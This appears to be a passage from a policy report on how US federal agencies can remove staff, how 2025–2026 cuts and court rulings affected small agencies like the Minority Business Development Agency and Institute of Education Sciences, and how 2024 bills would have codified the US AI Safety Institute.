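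Drafters have good reason to leave the number of staff out of a founding statute, because they can't know how much work the body will have in twenty years or how many people new equipment will replace. Congress mostly controls staffing through the annual budget instead. When it does write a number into law, the number is often a maximum, like the cap of 143 on the Office of Technology Assessment's permanent staff. A maximum doesn't prevent a department head from cutting staff.

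A statute that gives a body duties implies some minimum staff, since someone has to carry them out. But unless Congress specified the number, executive officials make the first estimate of how many people the duties require.

### Ways to remove federal staff

The government changed many of its dismissal and layoff rules in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the rules as of December 2026, roughly from the quickest method to the slowest. The last row covers a new category of senior employee.

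| Method | Who is exposed | Advance notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal during probation | New employees | No fixed period | On a few narrow grounds |
| Expiry of an appointment | Staff hired for a fixed time | None beyond the end date | None |
| Resignation offer | Anyone who accepts | The deadline in the offer | Usually none |
| Administrative leave | Anyone | None | Usually none while pay continues |
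| Reassignment | Anyone | Varies | Usually only after dismissal for refusing to move |
| Reduction in force | Anyone whose position the agency abolishes | 60 days, or at least 30 with special approval | Yes, over whether the agency followed the rules |
| Removal from Schedule Policy/Career | Senior staff whose jobs influence policy | None required | None to the independent appeals board |

### New and fixed-term employees

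New federal employees normally serve a probationary period of one year, or up to two in some posts. During that time the agency can dismiss them without proving that they did anything wrong. Since 2025, the job has also ended automatically when this period ends unless the agency certifies that it wants to keep the employee.

An employee who loses a job this way can appeal to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. According to OPM's guide to its new appeals programs, OPM (2026), the appeal must claim that the employing agency acted because of partisan politics, the employee's marital status, or something that happened before it hired the employee. An employee cut only to reduce the size of the staff has no ground for appeal. The employee has 30 days to file, and OPM decides most cases from written submissions.

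The Merit Systems Protection Board, which is separate from OPM, used to hear these appeals. A 2025 executive order declared the old procedures "inoperative and without effect", according to OPM's proposal to take over the cases. OPM is an awkward choice to judge them because a court ruled in September 2025 that it had unlawfully directed the mass firing of probationary employees that February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). Those firings affected about 25,000 people, and the government has appealed the ruling, according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. OPM says it will keep its adjudicators separate from anyone involved in a challenged dismissal.

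Probation is a particular danger for a young expert body. A fifty-year-old agency will have only a small share of its staff on probation at any time, but a body that opened last year may have hired nearly everyone in the past twelve months.

Expert bodies also hire scientists for fixed periods, often for a particular project, and managers can cut these staff by letting their appointments expire. Under the layoff rules that took effect in September 2026, such an expiry is not a layoff and requires no layoff notice, according to *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* by OPM director Kupor (2026). An agency can also end a temporary appointment of a year or less before it expires without comparing the employee with colleagues, but it must give written notice.

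### Resignation offers, paid leave and reassignment

In early 2025 the administration offered to pay employees across the government through September if they resigned. AFGE, a federal employees' union, argued in court that the offer promised money Congress had not approved and gave employees too little reliable information to decide. A judge dismissed the case without ruling on those claims, and the union has appealed.

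Someone who accepts such an offer has left voluntarily, so they usually have nothing to appeal. This helps explain why so few of the 2025 departures from the federal government counted as involuntary, although some people surely resigned because they expected a layoff. An expert body may lose its best people first, because they can most easily find work elsewhere.

Administrative leave stops work faster than any other method. An official tells employees to stay home, often starting the same day, while their pay continues. The office can stop functioning overnight even though every employee still has a job. The Department of Health and Human Services put 10,000 full-time employees on leave in 2025 as it eliminated more than a dozen of its units, according to Judge John McConnell's ruling in a related case (McConnell (2025), in *Memorandum and Order*).

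An agency can also reassign specialists to unrelated work or to another city. The layoff rules cover a reassignment only if it displaces another employee. Under the 2026 rules, the procedures that let employees follow their work no longer apply when an agency moves it internally, only when it moves to a different agency.

An employee who refuses a distant move can be removed from their job, and can normally appeal only the removal. In 2026 the Department of Agriculture planned to move Washington staff to regional hubs and close or shrink some offices. According to AFGE, a judge temporarily paused the relocation deadlines that autumn and barred the department from punishing employees who declined to move.

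### Reduction in force

A reduction in force is the formal layoff procedure. It takes longer than the other methods and gives employees more rights, but it can remove people with decades of service. An agency may use it because of a lack of work, a shortage of funds, a limit on staff numbers, or a reorganization. If a founding statute doesn't mention staffing, it doesn't rule out any of these reasons.

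The agency first decides which employees will compete with each other to keep their jobs. This group, called a competitive area, can be one unit on the organization chart if it has its own work, staff and supervisor. If the agency creates or substantially changes an area in the 90 days before the layoff notices, OPM must approve it. A small testing unit inside a large agency could be its own area, and its staff would then have no right to take jobs from lower-ranked employees elsewhere in the agency.

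Within the area, the agency ranks people who hold interchangeable positions and releases the lowest-ranked first. According to Government Executive (2026), the main change in the new rules is to put recent performance reviews ahead of tenure.

Suppose a fictional Office of Battery Safety must lay off one of two chemists. The first has worked there for twenty years, and her last three ratings were all "fully successful", worth 3 points each, for a total of 9. The second has worked there for four years and has two "outstanding" ratings, worth 7 points each, and one rating a level lower, worth 5, for a total of 19. The office therefore lays off the first chemist. Military veterans get 3 extra points, or 5 if they have a serious disability from their service, but even 5 more points would not change the result. She would probably have kept her job under the old rules, which gave more weight to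 length of service.

This change may help a new body keep talented young scientists once they finish probation. It also makes employees more dependent on the managers who rate them. The agency can lay off probationary employees without ranking them.

Employees who do compete generally receive 60 days' written notice. OPM can let an agency shorten this to as little as 30 days. A released employee who is qualified for a lower-ranked colleague's job may have a right to it if it is in the same competitive area.

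If the agency abolishes every position in the area within 180 days, it doesn't have to rank anyone or offer anyone another job, so closing a small office can be simpler than cutting it in half. A statute that requires the office to exist may make closing it harder, because someone has to remain. But officials could try to put the few posts the law requires in a separate unit and abolish the rest.

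Appeals of layoffs announced since September 2, 2026 also go to OPM. The employee must show that the agency didn't properly follow the law or the layoff rules, so an appeal is a poor way to argue that the office needed more staff. OPM aims to issue a first decision within 120 days and says the Merit Systems Protection Board resolved only 55.8 percent of its fiscal 2025 cases that quickly. Faster decisions would help laid-off employees, but OPM's director, who answers to the president, can reopen a decision before it becomes final. Members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers, cannot use this appeal, according to OPM's *Reduction in Force (RIF) Appeals*.

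### Senior staff in Schedule Policy/Career

After probation, most federal employees must get notice and a chance to respond before an agency can fire them for poor performance or misconduct, and they can appeal a firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In June 2026 President Trump took these protections away from about 8,000 employees by moving them into Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies had seven days to notify them. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) argues that an elected president must be able to remove people who influence policy.

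According to McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, these employees can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or firing to the board. They also lose severance pay if the agency gives poor performance or misconduct as its written reason. Defense One (2026) reports that their complaints now go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel.

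In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) found that about 97 percent of the positions are at or above the highest grade of the government's general pay scale. The Commerce Department was among the five agencies with the most positions. Most of the job titles are managerial, but Bednar also found epidemiologists and health scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and could not tell what policy work they did.

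The first transfer was much smaller than the 50,000 employees the administration had estimated. Bednar suspects the administration started with the cases that are easiest to defend in court and will add more later. By August, agencies had already begun advertising new jobs in the category (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). If the lawsuits against the category fail, a department could take control of an expert body by replacing a few senior people, without laying off anyone else.

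The administration has also fired some career employees without following civil service procedures, citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. A federal judge rejected that argument in October 2026, according to *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (Wagner, 2026).

### The orders of February and March 2025

Trump signed three orders in early 2025 that encouraged agencies to use these methods. The first, on February 11, directed agencies to plan large layoffs, starting with offices whose functions no law required.

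The next two orders applied to particular bodies, including some that Congress had established. On February 19 Trump signed *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, which covered a small group of bodies, including the US Institute of Peace. On March 14, in *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, he ordered seven others to shrink to "the minimum presence and function required by law", including agencies that fund museums and libraries, mediate labor disputes and support minority-owned businesses.

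The March order gave each agency head seven days to send the White House budget office a report explaining which components and functions the law required "and to what extent". The budget office would then reject any funding request that did not fit the order.

To write such a report, an official has to separate the work the statute requires (what the agency "shall" do) from the work it only permits (what the agency "may" do). The optional work is cut, and the official then has to decide how few people could do the required work. The statute may contain almost nothing about that.

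The Battery Safety Act, for example, requires the office to test new types of car battery. One official might conclude that the office has to test every new type on the market, which takes 60 people. Another might decide that testing a few types each year is enough, and that two people could hire a contractor to do the tests. The wording allows both interpretations. The March order gave no method for choosing between them, but its demand for a "minimum" favored the second.

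House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) complained that the instruction showed "a fundamental misunderstanding, or deliberate disregard" of how such agencies work. Events at the four agencies in McConnell's case support that complaint. Officials fired, reassigned or put on leave all or almost all of the employees, and McConnell found that this left the agencies unable to carry out their statutory duties. If he is right, the officials cut below the minimum that the order told them to keep. The government has appealed his ruling, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center.

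### The Minority Business Development Agency

Of those four agencies, the Minority Business Development Agency comes closest to a test of what codification does. President Nixon created it by executive order in 1969, and Congress codified it in 2021 in a large infrastructure act. Like NIST, it belongs to the Commerce Department, so Secretary Howard Lutnick was responsible for both in 2025. The agency mainly helps businesses and does little technical research, but it had the legal change that supporters of the AI Safety Institute wanted for the institute.

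The agency had roughly 50 employees at the start of 2025, according to Giving Compass. In late March, about two weeks after the March 14 order, the department put dozens of them on administrative leave. In April it sent layoff notices to 32 employees, National Review reported. The department also canceled all the agency's grants and its contracts with local business centers, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

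Almost nobody was left to do the agency's work, though accounts differ on the number. Giving Compass counts five people, who received layoff notices on April 9, while Crowell counts three. Giving Compass describes the rest of the staff as already laid off in March, but most were probably still on paid leave.

In May McConnell ordered the government to stop carrying out the March order at the agency. Thirty-five employees returned to their offices on May 20, according to IAM Union (2025). The department also withdrew its cancellation of the grants and contracts.

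The department tried again on October 10, during a government shutdown, when it sent layoff notices to 24 employees. They were all the employees the agency had left, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Administration Lays Off Last of Minority Business Development Agency*. The department cited a "lack of funding" and said that their functions "are not consistent with the Secretary's priorities". The spending act that ended the shutdown in November canceled layoffs made during it, so the department withdrew the notices.

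| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 50 |
| April 2025 | 3 to 5 at work, the rest on leave or laid off |
| May 20, 2025 | 35 back at work |
| October 10, 2025 | About 24, all with layoff notices |
| November 2025 | Layoff notices withdrawn |

The agency lasted 52 years without a statute, then faced near-total closure less than four years after getting one. This timing doesn't show that the statute hurt the agency, because opposition to it was much stronger in 2025 than for most of its history. National Review connects the cuts to a wider campaign against programs that Republicans associated with diversity, equity and inclusion. An AI testing body might not attract the same hostility.

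Without the 2021 act, Trump could probably have abolished the agency by revoking the order that authorized it. The act prevented that and gave the states that sued a law to cite. Thirty-five people therefore returned to work partly because of codification, but their return depended on a lawsuit and came after almost two months in which the agency had stopped nearly all its work.

The statute protected the size of the staff much less. Between early 2025 and October the agency lost about half its employees, even though a court had blocked the spring layoffs. About 11 of them left after the May return, and most of those 11 probably resigned, retired or moved to other jobs. People have good reason to leave an office whose department is trying to close it, and a court can't order them to stay. The 24 who remained in October owed their jobs to a spending act as well as to the founding statute.

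### The Institute of Education Sciences

The Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, is a better example of an expert body. Congress established it in 2002. Its largest division, the National Center for Education Statistics, has its origins in an 1867 law, according to KQED. The center collects basic figures on American schools and runs the Nation's Report Card, which tests how well students read and do mathematics.

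In February 2025 the administration canceled nearly $900 million of the institute's contracts. The next month the Education Department announced layoffs of about half its employees. The layoffs cut the institute's staff from about 170 to about 20, according to *Department of Education Initiates Reduction in Force* (2025), published by AERA, an association of education researchers. The statistics center went from nearly 100 employees to three, The EDU Ledger reports.

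Education Week's *Dramatic Cuts to Ed. Data Programs Will Have Far-Reaching Consequences, Researchers Warn* (2025) gives a lower figure for the institute, 105 of the 167 positions it had in 2023. That count covers only union-represented jobs, which probably explains most of the gap.

The layoffs did not change the center's legal duties, which include several data collections required by federal law. One laid-off employee told K-12 Dive that "they deleted the agency for all intents and purposes". In studies of agency lifetimes, the center would still count as a surviving agency, and one of the oldest in the government, but its age did not protect its staff.

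Much of the center's work depends on private research firms. According to FedScoop, the department seemed to be restoring some of their contracts soon after the layoffs. Contractors can keep a survey running, but someone in the government still has to decide what to measure and check the results. Three people could hardly do this properly for all of the center's collections.

The law also gave the center's commissioner a six-year term to protect the job from party politics. Peggy Carr's term ended abruptly after recommendations from DOGE. She has since said she has seen evidence that some of the center's recent data is "not what it should be", and she worries that too few people remain who know how to manage it. She has reason to criticize the people who removed her, but she also knows the center's work unusually well.

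The cuts had lasting effects. In August 2026, almost a year and a half after the layoffs, the American Statistical Association concluded that the center needed major changes but was too unstable to make them on its own, according to Sparks (2026), in *Education Data Collection Has Cratered Under Trump. Can It Be Rebuilt?*

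## Statutory clauses that limit staff cuts, and how courts have enforced them

The March 2025 order let officials decide the minimum staff a statute required, though a more specific statute leaves them less discretion. Congress has written several kinds of clause that protect an agency's work, structure or staff. The 2025 cuts led to lawsuits over how much the law required agencies to keep.

### Kinds of protective clause

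| What the clause protects | Example | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A duty with a deadline | The US Interagency Council on Homelessness must write a national plan | "shall update such plan annually" |
| A named office | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must have a fair lending office | "shall establish within the Bureau" |
| A minimum number of staff | The homelessness council must employ regional coordinators | "not less than 5" |
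| An agency's functions and capacity | The Secretary of Homeland Security may not shrink the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | "may not substantially or significantly reduce" |
| A leader's job | The president may remove a Federal Trade Commission member only for listed causes | "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" |
| How an agency uses its money | Commerce Department agencies must warn Congress of certain changes | "reorganizes or renames offices" |

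Anyone can see when an agency misses a statutory deadline, but an official can meet the deadline with a thin report written by two people. Likewise, an office named in a statute can have only one employee.

A clause that sets a minimum number of staff is the most precise of these, but the number becomes outdated. If a president orders agencies to shrink to the legal minimum, officials may also treat the number as a target.

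Congress wrote the FEMA clause in 2006, after the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina. It protects the agency's capability to do its work as well as its formal functions, so a large layoff could violate the clause even if the agency kept every legal duty. That makes it a better model for protecting specialists than a list of duties, although a judge would still have to decide how large a reduction counts as "substantial".

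### The rider on reorganizations

The yearly act that funds the Commerce Department and several science agencies has long carried a rider, or attached condition, about reorganizations. Under the fiscal 2024 version, an agency could not reprogram money (shift it from one use to another within an account) to reorganize or rename an office, or to cut a program's funding or personnel by 10 percent, unless it notified the House and Senate appropriations committees 15 days in advance. Congress kept the 2024 conditions in its full-year spending act for 2025, but it can change or drop them each year.

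The rider applies to "offices, programs or activities" and does not require them to be created by statute. An office that a department head set up therefore seems to get the same protection as a statutory one.

The protection is weak, though. The committees can object, and can punish the agency in the next budget, but they can't stop the change. Congress could not easily strengthen the rider by requiring the committees' approval, because the Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* suggests that a committee cannot hold such a veto. An agency might also argue that a layoff is not a reprogramming if it shifts no money. And a laid-off scientist would probably struggle to convince a judge that she lost her job because the agency failed to notify Congress.

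Congress can make riders much stronger. The one that canceled the shutdown layoffs in November 2025 took effect without a court ruling.

### Who may sue

Most protective clauses help only if someone can sue to enforce them. A plaintiff in federal court has to show that it was injured itself, not just that officials are ignoring the law.

In April 2025, 21 states sued over cuts at the Minority Business Development Agency, the Institute of Museum and Library Services, and the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labor disputes. They later added cuts at the homelessness council to the suit. The states had lost grants and could no longer get mediators for disputes with their own employees. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit accepted these as real injuries in *State of Rhode Island v. Trump* (2025).

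A union and several nonprofits had less success in a 2025 case. A judge ordered six agencies to take back thousands of dismissed employees, but the Supreme Court suspended the order because it thought the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal term for a sufficient injury, according to *Federal Administrative Law Cases and Materials* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026).

Dismissed employees have the most obvious injury, but courts often refuse to be the first to hear their claims, because the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 set up a separate system for disputes over federal jobs. An employee usually has to start with an administrative body such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, and can go to an appeals court only afterwards. A single specialized system should treat similar employees more consistently than hundreds of trial judges would.

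The system is slow, however. Probationary employees dismissed by the Homeland Security and Interior departments lost at the board and appealed. The Constitutional Accountability Center was still filing arguments in support of their appeal in July 2026, about 17 months after the mass firings of February 2025.

The board also decides only whether the agency dismissed a particular employee lawfully, not whether the agency has enough people left to do its work. Its independence is doubtful. According to Hickman and colleagues, Trump removed one of its members without giving a cause, an appeals court upheld the removal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

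Judges disagree about whether the 1978 act also prevents others from suing over mass layoffs. The First Circuit doubted that Congress meant "to bar every challenge to an unlawful effort" to close a statutory agency by firing everyone. If only the dismissed employees could sue, a state that had lost an agency's services would have no remedy. A D.C. Circuit panel later took a stricter view in a case brought by an employees' union.

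### What the Rhode Island injunction restored

On May 13, 2025, Judge McConnell issued a preliminary injunction in the states' case, a court order that prevents harm while the full case is considered. If the three original agencies had dismissed employees or put them on leave to carry out the March 14 order, the injunction required the agencies to return those employees to the status they had before that order. It also required the agencies to resume grant payments in the states that had sued.

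Under the injunction, an agency could still cut staff if it gave a reasoned explanation and could still meet all its statutory duties. It could also make personnel decisions unrelated to the March order. The injunction therefore protected employees mainly because the agencies needed them to do work the law required.

The library agency put all 77 of its employees on leave on March 31, according to McConnell, though the appeals court noted that twelve remained at one point. The American Library Association (ALA, 2025) reported that staff were back at work by May 21, about seven weeks after the leave began and eight days after the injunction. The agency was then starting to restore grants it had canceled.

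At the Minority Business Development Agency, the department put most employees on leave and reassigned the few others, so nobody was doing the agency's work. In May, 35 people returned after about two months away.

Many library agency employees left despite being returned to the payroll. By December 2025 the agency was processing grants again with about half of its former staff of more than 70, according to Publishers Weekly's *IMLS restores competitive grant funding* (2025). Some of those who left had taken resignation offers and others had found new jobs. The estimate comes from one former employee who asked not to be named, but the minority business agency also lost about half its staff.

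McConnell ruled for the states in November 2025, this time after considering the full case. The government appealed in January 2026. The library agency withdrew from the appeal in April, but the other agencies' appeal had not yet reached oral argument by mid-2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Gutting IMLS and Other Small Agencies*.

The library agency also settled a separate lawsuit that month. It canceled all its 2025 layoffs and let the affected employees return, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Plaintiffs settle with Trump administration*. It also agreed to continue all the research its statute requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Settles Challenge to Library Agency Cuts* (2026). The offer to return came about a year after the layoffs, when many of those employees had presumably found other work.

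### How a stay lets cuts proceed

A stay suspends a judge's order during an appeal. An appeal can last more than a year, so a stay may determine whether an office ever gets its staff back. Before granting one, judges consider whether the appeal is likely to succeed, whether the government would suffer lasting harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and what the public interest requires.

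The Supreme Court granted two important stays in July 2025. One, in *Trump v. AFGE*, concerned the February 11 order that told federal agencies to plan large layoffs. A trial judge had blocked much of the effort. The Supreme Court lifted that block because it thought the order was probably lawful, but it gave no opinion on any agency's layoff plan. Plaintiffs could still challenge a particular plan, but many employees would receive layoff notices before that was possible.

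In *McMahon v. New York*, plaintiffs including school districts and teachers' unions challenged the Education Department layoffs that had nearly emptied the Institute of Education Sciences. In May 2025, a trial judge ordered the department to reinstate the employees. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused to suspend that order in *State of New York v. McMahon* (2025). The Supreme Court then suspended it without giving reasons, so the department did not have to take the employees back while the appeal continued.

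Government lawyers relied on *McMahon* in other layoff cases. In *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2025), they called another state lawsuit "functionally indistinguishable" from *McMahon*. Lower courts had reason to consider this comparison, because the Supreme Court had said that its temporary orders should guide them in "like" cases.

The First Circuit waited for the Supreme Court to rule in *McMahon* before deciding on the states' injunction. In September 2025 it refused a stay because it found the cases different. By the government's account, the Education Department had kept most of its employees, while the three small agencies had lost nearly all of theirs. The government also did not dispute that the states would lose services.

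That decision protects other agencies less than it might seem to. The court rejected two of the government's main arguments partly because the government had not raised them when it asked McConnell for a stay. One was that the civil service system should handle the dispute. In another case, the government could raise both arguments in time.

The comparison with the Education Department also weakens the position of a small expert office in a large department. If judges ask only whether the whole department can still function, officials could nearly empty such an office, as they did the Institute of Education Sciences, without appearing to dismantle anything. The First Circuit was more receptive when states challenged the elimination of more than a dozen units in the Department of Health and Human Services, so the law on this point is unsettled.

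### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to police lenders and handle complaints about them. The case over its staff, *NTEU v. Vought*, has lasted longer and changed direction more often than the Rhode Island case.

On March 28, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the CFPB to reinstate dismissed employees with back pay and barred it from dismissing anyone else except for good cause specific to that employee. She also required it to maintain its complaint portal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump administration can resume plans to fire more than 1400 CFPB employees* (2025).

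The D.C. Circuit partly suspended her order, and the bureau then dismissed most of its employees. Jackson blocked the dismissal of 1,483 people. On April 28 the appeals court barred the bureau from carrying out any layoffs, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

In August a divided panel of the same court threw out Jackson's injunction. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that claims over lost jobs "must proceed through the specialized-review scheme" for federal employees, as quoted in WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*. The panel also held that the union had not identified a final agency action that a court could review, Banking Dive reports. The panel thought the union had combined many separate decisions into one supposed plan to close the bureau. Judge Nina Pillard dissented because she thought the bureau would probably have disappeared by the end of March if Jackson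 had not stepped in.

The panel delayed its ruling so that the union could ask for a rehearing, and the injunction remained in force.

While the union's request was pending, the government told Jackson that the bureau might run out of money. The bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve's earnings instead of a yearly appropriation, and the government said there were no earnings to draw on. An order that protected only the employees' jobs would have been of little use if nobody could pay them. The full D.C. Circuit then agreed to rehear the case. Jackson later called the government's notice a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau and clarified her injunction, according to Mealey's *CFPB Firings Preliminary Injunction Clarified After En Banc Rehearing Granted* (2026).

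In March 2026 the bureau proposed a less drastic plan to cut its staff from 1,174 to 556, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). On June 19 the full court refused to let the plan take effect immediately and sent the question back to Jackson. Her injunction stayed in place in the meantime, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026).

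Jackson must decide whether 556 people could do what the statute requires, such as conducting examinations and maintaining the complaint database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings*. That is harder to decide than whether an agency with no staff can function, and her answer may help show how deeply an agency can cut staff while still meeting its duties.

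The bureau has shrunk despite the injunction that blocked its mass layoff. It tried to dismiss 1,483 employees in April 2025, so it must have had at least that many then. By March 2026 it had at least 309 fewer.

### Leaders after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has often tried to protect agencies by limiting the president's power to remove their leaders. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not do so for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

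The commission writes rules for businesses, judges cases and sues companies. The Court reasoned that these are executive powers, that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection. The dissenters argued that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

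Dozens of other boards and commissions have similar clauses, which now seem unlikely to survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

The position of a purely expert body is less clear. The Court said an agency uses executive power when it executes a mandate from Congress "against private parties". It also said that some offices may have no executive power, and that investigating and gathering information may merely assist Congress. A body that tests products and publishes the results could argue that it is such an office. But the Court warned that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on the president, so a removal limit inside an executive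 department would still be open to challenge.

Lewis's finding that agencies with fixed-term leaders last longer comes from a period when *Humphrey's Executor* was still law. The association may be weaker now that presidents can more easily dismiss such leaders early.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it can act. The Senate could then restrain a president by refusing to confirm new members. This would be a risky way to protect an expert body, because empty seats alone could stop the Chemical Safety Board, for example, from approving reports.

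The questions the Court left open in *Slaughter* may pose a greater risk to ordinary employees than the ruling itself. The Court did not decide whether Congress may restrict the removal of lower-ranking officers. Civil service protections rest largely on nineteenth-century rulings about such officers, and *Slaughter* may have put those rulings in doubt.

### Staffing as a management choice

The government's main defense is that Congress assigns tasks to an agency and lets managers decide how many people those tasks require. This argument is serious because computers and contractors can replace employees, and an agency could not become more efficient if every duty guaranteed the jobs of the people who once performed it. Congress can also set a minimum staff, so when it doesn't, it has probably left the choice to managers.

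Judges are badly placed to make that choice for them. A judge would have to estimate how long the work takes, mostly from the testimony of employees who want to keep their jobs and managers who want to remove them. In the Rhode Island case, the government complained that the injunction would let Judge McConnell "second-guess" its staffing decisions. The First Circuit accepted that the government probably could not recover salaries it paid to reinstated employees, even if it later won.

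The government also objects to lawsuits filed before a cut has caused any failure. It argued that the consumer bureau's union should have waited for a layoff before suing, according to American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case*. Waiting would give a judge better evidence of whether the remaining staff could do the work. But specialists may take other jobs in the meantime, and a later court order could not make them come back.

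The government's best precedent is *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had ended a program that treated disabled children, and the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the decision. No statute had established the program, and Congress had funded the Service with a lump sum that the Service could divide as it chose. Most expert units that a department head creates are in much the same position.

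McConnell thought the agencies in his case were different because Congress had created each by statute, given each its own appropriation, and written rules about its staff and operations. He relied on *Lincoln* itself, which says Congress can limit an agency's discretion "by putting restrictions in the operative statutes". On this view, naming a body in a statute helps, but its employees have a stronger case if Congress also gives it a separate budget and specific instructions.

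The government's argument is convincing when a judge would have to choose between 60 employees and 80, but much less so when an agency has too few people to do the required work at all.

### Clauses definite enough to enforce

The easiest staffing question for McConnell in the case was about the homelessness council. The council had concluded in its reorganization plan that it needed at least 13 employees to carry out its duties. A few weeks later, after a directive from DOGE, it cut its staff to two.

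The statute requires the council to employ an executive director and at least five regional coordinators. The cut left two people for at least six required posts, so McConnell didn't have to estimate how much work the council had. He ruled that the cut was contrary to law, and also arbitrary because the council had ignored its own estimate.

He identified no such number for the other agencies. He relied on their duties, which were enough because the government had removed nearly everyone. The same duties would have been harder to enforce if half the staff had remained. Jackson faces roughly that situation at the consumer bureau. She can measure the bureau's work on the complaint database and the examinations, but the statute doesn't specify how many people they require.

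McConnell could also rely on a specific appropriation for each agency. Congress had provided $294.8 million for the library agency and $4.3 million for the homelessness council, and the cuts left them unable to spend the money as Congress had directed. GAO separately found that the library agency had unlawfully withheld funds. An exact sum makes such a failure easy to prove, but it doesn't protect staff by itself, because an agency could spend a research budget on outside contracts and dismiss its own scientists.

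Even a precise staffing clause protects only the posts it requires. The homelessness council's statute required six people, so the council could have complied by keeping only those six, fewer than half the employees it said it needed.

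## The 2024 bills to codify the US AI Safety Institute

In 2024 two bills in Congress would have established the AI Safety Institute by statute. A committee in each chamber approved its own version, and companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the effort. Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Neither would have set a minimum staff for the institute or protected its head from dismissal.

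### Who created the institute

The Biden administration announced the institute, a new Commerce Department body inside NIST, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to have NIST write guidelines and develop tests for AI systems, but it does not mention a safety institute. Press accounts often credit the order with creating the institute. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* is imprecise when it reports that Biden created the institute by executive order, as is Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024) when it describes the institute as "currently authorized by" the order.

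The department therefore created the institute, and much of its early work came from the order. The department's phrase "at the direction of President Biden" is consistent with this, because a president can tell a secretary to set up an office without including that instruction in an executive order.

Revoking the order could therefore cancel the tasks it had assigned, but closing the institute would take a separate decision by the department.

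NIST also didn't need the order to work on AI, because its statute already had a section on AI, which covers the voluntary framework NIST publishes for managing AI risks. In October 2024 a national security memorandum gave the institute further duties, including serving as the government's main contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. A president could revoke the memorandum too, but would have to do so separately from the order.

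### The first budget and staff

The institute started with little money. Congress provided $10 million in March 2024, the same year it cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 percent. In July NIST received a one-time payment of another $10 million from a government fund for modernizing technology, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. Britain's AI Safety Institute began with £100 million and more than 30 technical staff, according to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with dangerous technologies.

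The Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the institute's first director in February 2024. That spring it recruited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead the institute's work on AI safety. By autumn the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major new models before release, and a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organizations was helping it develop guidance.

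### What the bills required

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act in April 2024. Its first cosponsor was Todd Young, a Republican. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act that September with Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and the leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee.

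The table compares the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, as the committee sent it to the full Senate, with the House's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, as Obernolte introduced it.

| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must create the body | "The Director", presumably of NIST | The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology |
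| Wording | "shall establish", within 90 days | "shall establish", if Congress provides money |
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Head | Not specified | The Under Secretary or someone the Under Secretary chooses |
| Minimum or maximum staff | None | None |
| Special expert hires across NIST | Limit rises from 15 to 30, until the end of 2035 | Limit stays at 15, extended from 2027 to 2029 |
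| Money authorized for the body | None | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| End date | None | Six years after enactment |

Both bills gave the duty in the first row to the same presidential appointee, though under different titles, because the Under Secretary is also NIST's director.

Both bills use "shall", so either would have made the institute a statutory body. The House bill made this requirement "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the Under Secretary would not have had to set up the center if Congress had provided no money. The bill's sunset clause would also have ended the statute around the end of 2030 unless Congress renewed it.

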